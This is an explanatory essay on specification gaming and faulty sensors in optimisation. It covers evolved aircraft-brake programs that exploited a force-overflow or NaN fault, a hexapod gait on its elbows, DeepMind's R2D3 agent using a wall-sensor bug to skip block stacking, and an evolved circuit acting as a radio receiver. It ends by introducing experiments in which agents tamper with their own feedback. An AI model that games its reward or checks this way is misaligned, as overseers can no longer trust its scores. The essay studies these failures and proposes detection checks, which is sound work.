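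Comparing versions 4 and 5 doesn't isolate the effect of the fault, because version 5 changed several other things. It stopped giving fallen robots the reward for staying up, a change the Farama Foundation credits with faster learning. It also removed inputs that were always zero, such as the entries for the fixed world, which made training 5–7% faster, according to the announcement.

Other software has inherited some of these differences. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant* uses the same contact-cost weight as Gym and leaves contact forces off by default, as Ant 4 does. MO-Gymnasium's *mo ant*, a version of the task with several objectives, added contact forces to its inputs and reward only in version 5. EnvPool's `post_constraint=False` setting reproduces the inputs from before version 5, so researchers can restore the fault to match an old result.

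## The evolved aircraft brake that overflowed a force calculation

In Ant and Humanoid, the contact-force reading was zero whatever the robot did, but some false readings appear only when a controller's actions trigger them. In the late 1990s Robert Feldt, a doctoral student at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, was evolving programs to brake landing aircraft in a simulator. Almost at once, some of the programs got near-perfect scores because the simulator mishandled something they did. In the best-known account, they created a force so large that its stored value rolled over to zero, though Feldt had given a different cause sixteen years before that account.

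### The braking task

The system stops aircraft on a runway. An incoming aircraft catches a cable attached to tape on two drums, and brakes on the drums slow the aircraft down. After every 10 metres of cable runs out, a program reads the length of the cable and the speed of the drum, and sets the brake pressure for the next 10 metres.

Feldt wanted many different programs for this job. A safety-critical system can run several programs and take a majority vote, but this helps only if they don't all fail on the same landing. Genetic programming, an evolutionary search whose candidates are computer programs, could produce many versions with little effort. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998), Feldt evolved 80 programs, five for each of 16 combinations of settings.

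Each run had a population of 1,000 programs and lasted 200 generations. The simulator, which Feldt had ported from C to Java, tested every program on 25 landings. The aircraft weighed between 4,000 and 25,000 kilograms and arrived at 30 to 100 metres per second, with a kinetic energy of at most 88.1 million joules.

A program had to stop the aircraft before 335 metres, and as close as possible to a target distance. *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (Feldt, 1998), a follow-up with 435 programs, set the target at 275 metres. The program had to keep the force in the cable at or below 360 kilonewtons and the pilot's deceleration at or below 2.8 g. It also had to keep the force on the aircraft's hook within a limit that depended on the aircraft's mass and speed.

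The fitness score was a sum of penalties, so a perfect program scored zero. A program that let the aircraft run past 335 metres received 80% of the maximum penalty for that criterion. Feldt explained in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999) that the other 20% depended on how fast the aircraft was still moving. A program that almost stopped the aircraft therefore scored better than one that never braked. Some runs also added small "linear" penalties of up to 30 points, such as one for stopping safely but away from the target.

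### Two accounts of the fault

Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Feldt, date the episode to 1997 and describe it as follows:

1. A program commands extreme braking.
2. The calculated force on the hook becomes too large for the computer's number format.
3. The stored value rolls over to zero.
4. The fitness function takes zero force to mean no stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot, and gives a perfect score.

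Feldt's earlier account is in the doctoral thesis *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (Feldt, 2002). In that account, the programs returned "not-a-number" (NaN), a value computers use for undefined results such as 0/0, in a specific state of the simulation. The simulator then treated the landing as a success "without expending any energy". The thesis does not mention an enormous force or a value that rolled over.

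The 2002 version deserves more weight. Feldt wrote it much closer to the event, and it fits the software better. The evolved programs used floating-point numbers, which in Java don't roll over. A result that is too large becomes infinity, which is greater than any limit, so a simple test of whether the force exceeded 360 kilonewtons would have caught the error.

The two accounts may describe parts of the same fault. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN, which Java converts to the integer 0. An extreme braking command could therefore have produced NaN and then a force of zero, but neither account describes that sequence.

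### How a large force can become zero

Rolling over is a property of integers. The following example is an illustration and does not use Feldt's number format.

A 16-bit unsigned integer can hold any whole number from 0 to 65,535. The number 65,536 needs a seventeenth bit, which the computer drops, so it stores 0. It stores 65,537 as 1, and any larger number as its remainder after division by 65,536. Suppose a simulator stores force in units of 10 newtons, so that the cable limit of 360 kilonewtons is stored as 36,000.

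| True force (kN) | In units of 10 N | Stored value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30,000 | 30,000 | Within limit |
| 500 | 50,000 | 50,000 | Penalty |
| 655.35 | 65,535 | 65,535 | Penalty |
| 655.36 | 65,536 | 0 | Within limit |
| 700 | 70,000 | 4,464 | Within limit |
| 1,100 | 110,000 | 44,464 | Penalty |

An extra 10 newtons turns the highest possible reading into the lowest. Every force from 655.36 to 1,015.36 kilonewtons passes, so a program doesn't need to hit that point exactly. The pattern repeats at higher forces, where about 55% of values pass.

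Stopping an aircraft requires force, so a program that brakes properly always produces a reading above zero. If the score rewards lower forces, even within the limit, a terrible landing that overflows the calculation can score better than a good one because its reading is lower.

A force of zero does not fully explain a perfect score. An aircraft with no force on it keeps rolling, and the simulator should have penalised it for passing 335 metres. If overflow produced the score, the simulator must have recorded zero force for the stress criteria while still treating the aircraft as stopped. Lehman and colleagues don't explain how that happened.

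### How not-a-number could pass every test

A single NaN value could have defeated all the criteria. Arithmetic involving NaN almost always gives NaN, and checking whether NaN is greater or less than another number always returns false.

Suppose the simulator continues a landing while the speed is greater than zero, then adds one penalty if the position is greater than 335 metres and another if the force is greater than its limit. If a program returns NaN as the brake pressure, the force, deceleration, speed and position become NaN in turn. Any "greater than" comparison with NaN is false, so the landing ends as if the aircraft had stopped, and neither penalty applies. Without the linear penalties, the total is zero, a perfect score.

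Feldt did not publish the faulty code, so this is only one way it could have happened. It does fit the remark about expending no energy, and a very short program would be enough. Let $v$ be the speed of the drum and $k$ the number of the current 10-metre checkpoint. The expression

$$\frac{v - v}{k - 27}$$

equals 0 at every checkpoint except the 27th, where it is 0/0. A program consisting of this expression would let the aircraft roll for 270 metres without braking and then return NaN. The expression has only seven symbols, while the smallest of Feldt's 80 published programs had 17. It works only if the system uses ordinary division. Many genetic programming systems replace division by zero with a safe result, and Feldt's papers don't specify which kind this one used.

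In the other account, an enormous force would tear off the hook or injure the pilot, whereas in this example the aircraft would reach the end of the runway at full speed. The simulator would score both landings as gentle.

The programs exploited a misreading without altering the simulator's code. They changed only the brake pressure, which they were meant to control.

### Why the search found it

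A person testing the simulator would probably vary the aircraft and keep the brake pressures reasonable. Feldt's final test was similar, with 10,000 landings covering 100 speeds for each of 100 masses. Such a test can cover the whole permitted range of aircraft without triggering the fault, because the fault depends on what the controller does.

Genetic programming starts with random expressions and no information about which brake pressures are sensible. In the published experiment, each run evaluated about 200,000 programs on a total of 5 million simulated landings. Mutation and recombination can also change a program's output drastically in one step. In the 16-bit example, heavy penalties between 360 and 655 kilonewtons would stop a search that raised the force gradually, but a random change can jump straight from 300 to 700.

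One such program is enough, because selection copies it quickly. Feldt's system chose parents by tournament, picking five programs at random and letting the best one reproduce. If a fraction $p$ of the population has a perfect score, the chance that a tournament includes at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - p)^5.$$

If one program in 1,000 starts with the exploit, the share using it rises to 0.5% after one generation, then to 2.5%, 12%, 46% and 96%. This calculation ignores the copies that mutation and recombination break, but it shows how an exploit could take over in five generations. Feldt reported that all the programs in the population soon used the exploit.

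### How Feldt found the fault

Feldt had expected the problem to take many generations to solve, but according to Lehman and colleagues, the early programs appeared to brake even heavy bombers very efficiently. After finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, Feldt suspected the simulator. Tracing one program's landing step by step made the fault easy to see, as Feldt recalled in the thesis. Feldt then fixed it, checked the simulator for similar faults and restarted the experiment.

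The task was hard without the exploit. In the published results, the 80 programs failed an average of 13% of the 10,000 test landings. The best failed 392 and the worst 3,609. In the thesis, Feldt concluded that the task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm. A perfect score within a few generations was therefore a strong warning sign. An exploit that improved the score only slightly, or worked on only a few of the 25 landings, would have been much easier to miss.

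A false force reading could also have misled the equipment's designers. In a later analysis of 400 programs, Feldt found that none had exceeded the cable's force limit, and suggested that a weaker and possibly cheaper cable might be enough. That suggestion is reasonable if the simulator calculates force correctly, but a simulator that recorded dangerous forces as zero would have led to the same suggestion.

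Feldt didn't mention the fault in the 1998 and 1999 papers, but did warn in the first that the evaluation environment must be free from errors because it is "a single point of failure" for every program developed with it. In the thesis, Feldt used the story to motivate a new tool that used evolutionary search to find revealing tests for ordinary software, and quoted Peter Bentley, another evolutionary computation researcher, who wrote that such bugs are "never reported in any publication".

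Feldt did not record how many runs used the exploit or whether the fault was already in the C version of the simulator. Later accounts changed other details. Feldt's papers describe a runway, but Lehman and colleagues place the system on an aircraft carrier. In a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*, quoted on the web page *A perfect score*, Derek Thompson wrote that the AI crashed the plane "over and over again", but neither account involving Feldt describes a crash.

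### Which checks would have worked

A range check on the brake pressure would probably have stopped the fault in either account. Real brakes have a maximum pressure, so the simulator could reject any command above it before calculating a force. A check that rejects commands below zero or above the maximum would still let NaN through, because both comparisons are false for NaN. Accepting only commands that are at least zero and at most the maximum would block it.

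Saturating arithmetic stores the largest available number when a result is too big. In the 16-bit example, it would store a force of 700 kilonewtons as 65,535, which is well above the limit and earns a penalty. This would have fixed the fault that Lehman and colleagues describe, but not the one in the thesis, because NaN is neither larger nor smaller than any number.

An independent check on the stopping distance needs more than the 335-metre limit, which an aircraft that stops violently after 50 metres easily meets. The check has to take the landing speed into account. An aircraft that arrives at speed $v$ and stops in distance $d$ has an average deceleration of

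$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}.$$

An aircraft moving at 100 metres per second that stops in 50 metres decelerates at an average of 100 metres per second squared, or about 10 g. Staying within 2.8 g takes at least 182 metres. This calculation doesn't use the force reading, so it would reveal a violent stop that the simulator had recorded as gentle. If the aircraft's position was NaN, the check would work only if the program had to show a valid distance to pass.

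An energy check would be more general. To stop an aircraft, the brakes have to absorb its kinetic energy, up to 88.1 million joules in Feldt's tests. The simulator could multiply the recorded force by the distance travelled at each step, add up the results, and accept a landing only if the total roughly matched that energy. A recorded force of zero would give a total of zero, and NaN would not match anything. The check could also catch unforeseen faults, as long as they made the energy total wrong.

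## Two contact-sensor cases: a robot walking on its elbows and a wall switch that stayed on

Feldt's programs exploited an error in a force calculation. A contact sensor only has to detect whether two things are touching, but its readings can still mislead. In one simulation, a six-legged robot turned over and walked on its elbows instead of its feet, and its foot-contact readings were correct throughout. In another, an agent pressed a block against a wall switch so precisely that the switch stayed on after the block had stopped touching it.

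### A map of 15,625 kinds of gait

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) set out to help a damaged robot find a new gait in under two minutes. Before any damage occurs, a program uses a simulation of the intact robot to build a large collection of different gaits. If the real robot later loses a leg, it tries promising gaits from the collection until one works well enough.

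An ordinary search for the fastest gait would tend to produce many versions of the same one. The team therefore used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best solution of each type. They defined a gait's type by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. Every 30 milliseconds, the program recorded 1 for contact and 0 for no contact, and then averaged the record for each leg:

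$$x_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_i(t),$$

where $C_i(t)$ is the contact reading of leg $i$ at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. It assigned each average to one of five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. With six legs, this gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, and each combination is a cell in a map.

A gait is a list of 36 numbers that set how far and when the joints move. The search works as follows:

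1. Simulate 400 random gaits and store them in their cells, keeping only the best in each.
2. Pick a stored gait at random and copy it, giving each of its numbers a 5% chance of changing.
3. Simulate the copy for five seconds, recording its contacts and how far it travels in a set direction.
4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it travels farther than the gait already there.
5. Return to step 2.

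The team stopped after 40 million gaits, which took about two weeks on one computer. The finished map contained roughly 13,000 gaits, so about one cell in six was still empty.

The method worked on the physical robot. With one leg missing, the robot reached a median speed of 0.21 metres per second using gaits it found from the map, compared with 0.04 using a standard hand-designed gait. Researchers at the University of Cape Town still used the same recovery method for six-legged robots in *Automating damage recovery in a legged robot* (2025).

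### The cell for zero foot contact

One cell was for gaits in which all six contact values were zero. According to Lehman and colleagues, the team thought no gait could fill it. When the search filled it, the team watched the video and saw that the simulated robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows, the joints above its lower legs, with its feet in the air.

The robot's control program helps explain how this could work. In each leg, the third motor turns as far as the second but in the opposite direction, which keeps the lower leg vertical. When the robot lies level on its back, the same rule points the lower legs straight up. A movement that would normally lift a foot then pushes an elbow down against the floor.

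The robot's starting position did not disqualify the gait, because the program ignored the first few tenths of a second. Lehman and colleagues explain that this was meant to describe the gait once it had settled into a regular cycle. The wide categories may also have helped, because if the program rounded each average to the nearest of the five values, a foot could touch the ground for up to 12.5% of the time and its contact would still be recorded as zero.

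The result also depended on which part of the leg counted as touching the ground. Cully and colleagues describe the measurement as contact between each leg and the ground, whereas Lehman and colleagues refer to the foot. The simulator presumably checked only the feet, because if it had counted contact anywhere on the leg, it would have registered the elbows and put the gait in a different cell.

The episode is well documented. All four researchers who worked on the robot co-authored the survey by Lehman and colleagues, which links to a video of the gait. Three years before the survey, Defense One's *Building An Unkillable Robot* (2015) quoted the team telling the same story. The survey doesn't report how fast the gait was or how many of the team's eight maps contained it.

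The search sorted gaits into cells by foot contact and did not penalize contact. Each gait was scored on distance travelled and competed only with others in the same cell, so the robot gained no advantage over upright gaits by keeping its feet off the ground. The request was for the fastest gait the search could find with no foot contact, and the elbow gait met it as written. Lehman and colleagues list it among solutions that were unexpected but valid, separately from those that exploited bugs.

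Damage recovery didn't depend much on describing gaits by foot contact either. Cully and colleagues also built maps with ten other descriptions, such as the energy used by each leg. After 17 trials on a damaged simulated robot, the median speed with each alternative was within 17% of the speed with foot contact.

Turning over could have caused a more serious measurement problem on the physical robot, which estimated its distance travelled from a camera on its back. When the robot flipped over, the estimate could be wrong by several metres in either direction. The robot stopped trying new gaits once one reached 90% of the best speed it still expected from the map, so a large overestimate could have ended the search with the robot lying upside down.

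Cully and colleagues dealt with this by setting any distance below zero or above two metres to zero. The upper limit was reasonable, since the fastest simulated gaits covered about two metres in the five seconds allowed. A false reading between zero and two metres would still have passed.

### If foot contact were a safety limit

The elbow gait would be a problem if foot contact were used to measure harm. For example, a designer might want to protect the floor and the robot from hard impacts but measure impacts only at the feet. The table gives invented figures for three gaits over five seconds.

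| Gait | Speed (m/s) | Hard impacts at the feet | Hard impacts by any part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, upright | 0.30 | 40 | 40 |
| Gentle, upright | 0.20 | 10 | 10 |
| On elbows | 0.10 | 0 | 50 |

With a limit of 20 measured impacts, the fastest permitted gait is the gentle one, as the designer intended. Lowering the limit to 5 would make the robot more harmful, because it would permit only the elbow gait, which causes five times as many hard impacts as the gentle gait.

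This would be sensor gaming through a coverage gap, as with the Roomba that had a bumper only on its front. To close the gap, the designer would have to measure impacts on the elbows and the rest of the body as well as the feet. More accurate foot sensors would not help, because the feet really aren't hitting the floor.

### The switch that stayed on

The wall switch appeared in one of eight tasks set in a simulated 3D world. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) used the tasks to test R2D3, a learning agent from DeepMind, in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*. The agent sees the world in first person, and in most of the tasks its only reward is for reaching a large apple.

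In the Wall Sensor Stack task, the agent starts in a small room with two blocks and a sensor on the wall. The apple is in the next room, and the door between the rooms stays open only while a block is touching the sensor. If the agent holds a block against the sensor and then puts it down, the door should close. The intended solution is to stack the blocks so that one rests against the sensor, and then walk through the door.

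Three people used this method to record 100 demonstrations of the stacking task, with an average score of 8.6. On another task, people succeeded 54% of the time and averaged 5.4, which suggests that an apple is worth 10 points. If so, about 86 of the 100 stacking attempts probably succeeded.

R2D3 learned to press a block against the sensor in a precise way that kept the sensor active after the block stopped touching it. The door stayed open, so the agent could reach the apple without stacking anything.

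Gulcehre and colleagues attribute this to a bug in the environment but don't describe the faulty code. One possibility is that the program changed the reading only when contact began or ended:

$$o_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if contact begins at step } t \\ 0 & \text{if contact ends at step } t \\ o_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A sensor like this stays at 1 if the simulator fails to register the end of a contact. That could happen if the agent pushed the block slightly into the wall and the simulator corrected the overlap by moving the block away in a single jump. Checking the distance between the block and the sensor at every step would avoid this fault.

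### Why the demonstrations did not prevent it

R2D3 learns to predict how much reward each action will lead to, from recordings of its own behaviour and from the human demonstrations. On this task it learned best when 1 in 256 training sequences came from a demonstration. Each training batch had 32 sequences, so a demonstration sequence appeared once every eight batches on average.

The demonstrations still mattered, because the same agent trained without them earned no reward on any of the eight tasks. They probably led R2D3 to pick up the blocks and bring them to the sensor. But R2D3 could abandon the demonstrated method once it found another way to reach the apple.

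The agent also had many chances to find the bug by accident. Training lasted at least 10 billion steps, or about 20 million episodes if each one took 500 steps. If a press triggered the bug by chance in one episode in a million, that would have happened about 20 times.

R2D3 may then have preferred the bug because it was quicker and avoided the risk of the stack falling over. Each step of delay multiplied a reward's value by 0.997. If skipping the stack saved 100 steps, the apple would be worth $1/0.997^{100} \approx 1.35$ times as much at the start of the episode.

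Gulcehre and colleagues write that the agents achieved superhuman scores by exploiting the bug, but the average score can't have been superhuman. In the main experiment, one of the five training runs on this task improved quickly and the other four stayed flat. Even if the successful run always earned 10 points, the average over all five would be about 2, well below the human score of 8.6. The paper doesn't report how many runs used the bug.

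### The repair

The researchers fixed the bug and confirmed that the agent could learn to stack the blocks properly. DeepMind (2019) repeats this on its website almost word for word. Gulcehre and colleagues don't give a success rate or the number of training runs for the repaired task, so it is unclear how reliably the agent learned to stack.

The paper's main results come from the version with the bug. They include Wall Sensor Stack among the six tasks R2D3 learned, even though the agent had learned to open the door without stacking.

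Whether that should count as success depends on the experiment's purpose. Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind (2020), point out that finding a loophole can be a good sign when researchers are testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm has found a new way to achieve the objective it was given. The same behaviour is a failure if someone wants the blocks stacked. Gulcehre and colleagues were testing an algorithm, and discuss the exploit under the heading "Surpassing the experts". Their result is good evidence that R2D3 can improve on its demonstrations but no evidence that it can stack blocks.

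### Tests for each fault

The foot-contact readings were correct, but they did not include impacts between other parts of the robot's body, such as its elbows, and the ground. The wall sensor was in the right place but stayed on after contact had ended. A test that reveals one of these faults can easily miss the other.

Lowering each foot to the floor and lifting it would show that the foot sensors work, but would not reveal the coverage gap. A tester would also have to put the robot down on its back, sides and elbows. The robot's weight provides another check during training. When a robot walks steadily on level ground, the average upward force from the floor equals its weight, which is about 20 newtons for a hypothetical 2-kilogram robot. If the total force at the feet averages much less than that, another part of the body must be carrying the rest.

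A contact record of all zeros is also a warning sign. A robot would have to jump about 31 metres high to keep its feet off the floor for five seconds, so one that records no foot contact for that long is almost certainly resting on something else.

Measuring the body's orientation would help only if the program recorded the size of the angle. Cully and colleagues tried an alternative description that recorded how often the body tilted more than 0.9 degrees in each direction. With that description, a robot leaning slightly to one side could look the same as one lying on its back.

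The wall sensor's reading should be checked against the positions of the blocks. A simulator has both, so a short piece of code could flag every step at which the sensor is active but no block is near it. The code should calculate the distance itself, because the simulator's own record of contacts may contain the same bug.

Random presses are unlikely to reveal a fault that needs precise movements. If one random press in 10,000 triggers the fault, 1,000 presses have about a 90% chance of missing it. Checking the trained agent's episodes is more effective, because an agent that relies on the fault will trigger it repeatedly.

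Checking the rewards would not have revealed the bug, because the false reading affected the door and not the score. The agent did walk through the door and collect the apple, so each reward was correct.

A simpler test would be to remove one of the blocks. This would make the intended solution impossible, but an agent using the bug should still reach the apple, since the bug seems to need only one block. The zero-contact cell happened to be a similar test. The researchers thought no gait could fill it, and they watched the video when one did.

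Success at a supposedly impossible task doesn't always mean a sensor is faulty. Lehman and colleagues also describe a robot arm that had to move a small box after researchers disabled its gripper so that it could not open or close. They expected the arm only to push the box around, but MAP-Elites found movements that struck the box hard enough to force the fingers open and grip it. No sensor had given a false reading, and the researchers had underestimated what the arm could do with a disabled gripper.

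## The evolved circuit that picked up radio signals

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve circuits that would generate a steady signal of 25 kilohertz (25,000 cycles per second). Some circuits scored well by amplifying radio waves, apparently from PCs in the same laboratory, instead of generating their own signal. The researchers who found the wall-switch bug could fix it by correcting a program, but a physical circuit is harder to isolate because it can respond to its surroundings.

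Jon Bird worked at the University of Sussex and Paul Layzell at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories in Bristol. Their first-hand account gives the scoring formula, sampling times and measured voltages, but not the number of circuits that behaved this way or their exact scores. Some retellings are less careful. Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) credits a team from Duke University, presumably because a Duke website hosts a copy of the paper. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Dharna, Lu and colleagues call the circuit's score "near-perfect", but Bird and Layzell wrote only that fitness was high.

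### The evolvable motherboard

The experiment used a reconfigurable circuit board that Layzell had built at Sussex. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes a grid of 48 by 48 wires with about 1,500 electronic switches. The switches determine how the components on up to six plug-in boards connect, which allows about $10^{420}$ different circuits. A closed switch acts like a resistor of roughly 50 ohms.

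Each candidate in the evolutionary search was a list of switch settings. A PC loaded the settings onto the board in under a millisecond and scored the real circuit rather than a simulation.

The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that turns a steady power supply into a regularly repeating signal. Engineers usually set the timing with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, and slower signals need a larger capacitor or resistor. Large capacitors are difficult to build into a chip, so Layzell let the search use ten transistors and no capacitors.

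### How the score worked

Each circuit's output went to a converter that turned frequency into a steady voltage, with 3 volts for 25 kilohertz and a maximum of 6. It needed an input of more than 10 millivolts. After loading a circuit, the program waited 5 milliseconds for the instruments to settle, then took 20 readings at intervals of 100 microseconds. The scored part of the test therefore lasted 2 milliseconds. The fitness was

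$$
\begin{cases}
a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr) & \text{if } f > 60\text{ Hz}\\[2ex]
a & \text{if } f \le 60\text{ Hz.}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $a$ is the average strength of the output and $f$ is its average frequency. The values $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings, so their ratio is 1 for a perfectly steady signal. The constant $k$ is the converter's 0.12 volts per kilohertz.

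The term $a$ rewards any output, including noise. Layzell added it because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so a score for oscillation alone gave the search nothing to start from. The other term adds up to 3 points for a steady signal at the target frequency.

The 60-hertz cut-off was meant to exclude hum from the mains supply, which is at 50 hertz in Britain. But the formula would still give full credit to any outside signal near 25 kilohertz.

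The table shows the scores for some invented signals, assuming that $a$ is in volts.

| Output signal | Strength (V) | Frequency (kHz) | $f_{\min}/f_{\max}$ | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, on target | 0.10 | 25 | 1.0 | 3.10 |
| Picked up from outside | 0.03 | 24 | 0.9 | 2.62 |
| Generated, too slow | 0.10 | 15 | 1.0 | 1.90 |
| Mains hum | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A circuit that picks up a radio signal scores higher than one that oscillates on its own but too slowly. Selection could therefore discard a circuit that needed only a small adjustment and keep one that generated no oscillation itself.

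### Oscillators and receivers

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, with a frequency within 1% of the target and an output of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell struggled to work out what set these circuits' frequency. When they replaced the transistors with others of the same type, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. This is good evidence that the circuits were generating the signal, because a received signal keeps the frequency of its source whichever transistors amplify it.

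Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak, at about 10 to 50 millivolts, and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals that stayed stable enough during the 2-millisecond test to score well. The converter may also have hidden some of the fluctuation, because it took milliseconds to settle and so smoothed out faster changes.

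Under this formula, such a circuit could evolve in stages. At first, $a$ favours circuits that amplify whatever signal reaches them. Once the output passes 10 millivolts, the converter registers a frequency, and the larger term favours circuits whose received signal is close to 25 kilohertz.

To receive radio waves, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the board served as the aerial. They led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so very little of the charge that radio waves induced in the tracks could leak away. A steady current of one billionth of an amp produces 0.1 volts across that resistance, but only 50 billionths of a volt across a closed switch. At 25 kilohertz, stray capacitance would reduce the difference, but it would still be large.

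Bird and Layzell confirmed the high resistance with a test. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when a person brought a hand close to the board. It stayed high while the person remained there and fell if the person was earthed. The circuits were therefore sensitive to electric charge on a nearby body.

This makes radio reception plausible, but it doesn't identify the transmitter. Bird and Layzell state that nearby PCs generated the signals, but they don't report switching the PCs off, shielding the board or matching the signal to a particular machine. They are also cautious about whether the circuits were amplifying radio signals at all ("It seems that..."). I consider reception likely and the PCs a reasonable guess at the source.

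### An oscilloscope and a soldering iron

Layzell had already found a circuit that depended on test equipment. The task was to evolve a NOT gate, which gives a high voltage when its input is low and vice versa. Each candidate received 50 high and 50 low inputs in random order. After about 2,500 generations, the best circuit scored around 133,000 out of a possible 140,000.

The circuit had no connection to the board's 0-volt line and shouldn't have worked without one. Layzell found that current was reaching 0 volts through the oscilloscope attached to the output. The oscilloscope had a resistance of 10 million ohms, and the gate stopped working when it was unplugged. Swapping the transistor boards made almost no difference, so the circuit didn't rely on peculiarities of the original transistors. Bird and Layzell add that a simulation of the circuit worked with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope.

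Layzell used the oscilloscope to watch the output, while a separate converter measured the voltage for the fitness function. The gate did reverse its input during the tests, but only as part of a larger circuit that included his observation equipment.

Some of the evolved oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Unplugging it had probably caused a tiny disturbance in the power supply that stopped an oscillation already under way. Unlike the circuit that picked up radio signals, these oscillators didn't need anything from the outside source. When the researchers loaded them onto the board again, they worked whether the iron was on or off.

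Further tests showed that the oscillation did not start if the computer set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suggest that the circuit needed some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that only the original order produced. The oscillation therefore depended on how the circuit started, and anyone who stopped testing after unplugging the iron would have misidentified the cause.

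### Why a correct reading misled

The frequency converter correctly detected a signal near 25 kilohertz at the output, and the circuit had not tampered with the converter. The mistake was to infer that the board had generated the signal. The converter measures the voltage that reaches it, which can be the same whether the signal comes from the board or from a PC across the room, so a more accurate converter would have had the same problem.

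Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) describe a similar measurement problem in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, where they evolved oscillators on a modern reconfigurable chip. Their instrument counted how many times the output rose past 2 volts in one second. The best circuit reached the maximum score, but its pulses came at irregular intervals, and in later samples its frequency was off by as much as 100 hertz. The count was correct, but it did not measure whether the pulses were evenly spaced.

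### A failed oscillator or a new sensor

To an engineer who wanted an oscillator, the receivers were failures despite their good scores, and they would stop working if someone moved the PCs. They fit the definition of sensor gaming. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) similarly said that the circuit "cheated". Layzell told the magazine that the discovery had prompted "a mixture of respect and humor", like seeing a child solve a common problem in an original way.

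Bird and Layzell were more interested in how new senses arise. They wanted an artificial process that could turn existing parts to new uses, as evolution did when bones that once supported the gills of fish became part of the jaw and later part of the mammalian ear. They define a sensor as novel if the device, rather than the experimenter, determines which outside influences are useful. The circuit qualifies because nobody had designed the board's tracks as an aerial or told the search about radio waves.

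Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who evolved the circuit, knew of only one earlier device like it. In 1958 the cybernetician Gordon Pask put electrodes in a dish of iron salt solution, where metal threads grew along the paths that carried the most current. Pask rewarded useful behaviour with more current, and within about half a day the threads had formed an "ear" that could distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one.

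The comparison is limited because Pask rewarded the device for telling sounds apart, so the training was meant to make it sensitive to sound. The radio circuit was not rewarded for detecting PCs and would have scored at least as well if it had generated the same signal itself. It was a sensor in that it turned radio waves into a voltage, but nothing used that voltage to learn about the surroundings.

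The two readings are compatible. Bird and Layzell themselves wrote that evolution "had taken advantage" of a score that rewarded amplifiers. They disagree with the disappointed engineer only about what makes the result valuable.

### What a simulation would have missed

A simulator contains only the influences its programmer includes. An ordinary circuit simulator would have had no PCs, no radio waves and no copper tracks acting as aerials, so the receiver could not have evolved there. Bird and Layzell argue more generally that simulating the evolution of a truly new sensor is practically impossible, because the programmer has to specify in advance what each part can respond to.

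Simulating the finished circuits would not have distinguished the receivers from the oscillators either. A simulated receiver would produce no signal, but the real oscillators also failed to oscillate when the researchers simulated them with all the stray capacitance they expected. A lack of oscillation in simulation could mean that the real signal came from outside the circuit or that the model lacked some property of the board. The NOT gate worked in simulation only because someone already suspected that the oscilloscope played a part and added it to the model.

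### Checks on the bench

Physical tests can distinguish the two explanations more directly. Bird and Layzell report the first of these for a real oscillator.

| Test | If the board generates the signal | If it receives the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the transistors | Frequency may shift | Frequency stays the same |
| Enclose the board in earthed metal | Signal continues | Signal fades or disappears |
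| Carry the board away from the PCs | Signal continues | Signal weakens or changes |
| Transmit 20 kHz nearby | Output stays near 25 kHz | 20 kHz appears in the output |

These tests need care because the circuits are so delicate. A metal box changes the capacitance around the board and could stop a real oscillator, so the tester should put a known oscillator in the same box for comparison. Cables can also carry interference into the box. Switching off a PC may disturb the power supply, as the soldering iron did, so the tester should reload the circuit before deciding it has failed. The instrument used to detect the signal may also be part of the circuit.

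Moving the same board is important because copying the settings to another one would change the hardware as well as the location, and even nominally identical parts differ. Whitley and colleagues loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same model and got frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 megahertz.

A longer test would have caught the unstable signals automatically. Loading, settling and sampling took about 8 milliseconds per circuit, and sampling for 200 milliseconds instead of 2 would have made the total about 26 times longer. Running the longer test only on the best circuit in each generation would have added much less time. A steady outside signal would still have passed the longer test.

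Another approach is to vary the surroundings during evolution, so that a circuit can't score well by relying on one set of conditions. According to Whitley and colleagues, earlier evolved circuits had come to depend on temperature, humidity or nearby FM radio stations. Adrian Thompson at Sussex responded with the "Evolvatron", which exposed candidates to a controlled range of conditions as they evolved. This method would rule out the radio circuit only if the conditions included a shielded board or a room without PCs, and an experimenter who had thought of that could have shielded the board from the start.

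## Experiments in which agents could alter their own feedback

Bird and Layzell found their radio receivers by accident, but other researchers have deliberately built simulated worlds in which an agent can tamper with its feedback by changing the instrument or the channel that carries its reading. The simulator also keeps a true score that the agent can't change, so researchers can count how often the agent tampers and compare training methods.

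### The bucket and the tomatoes

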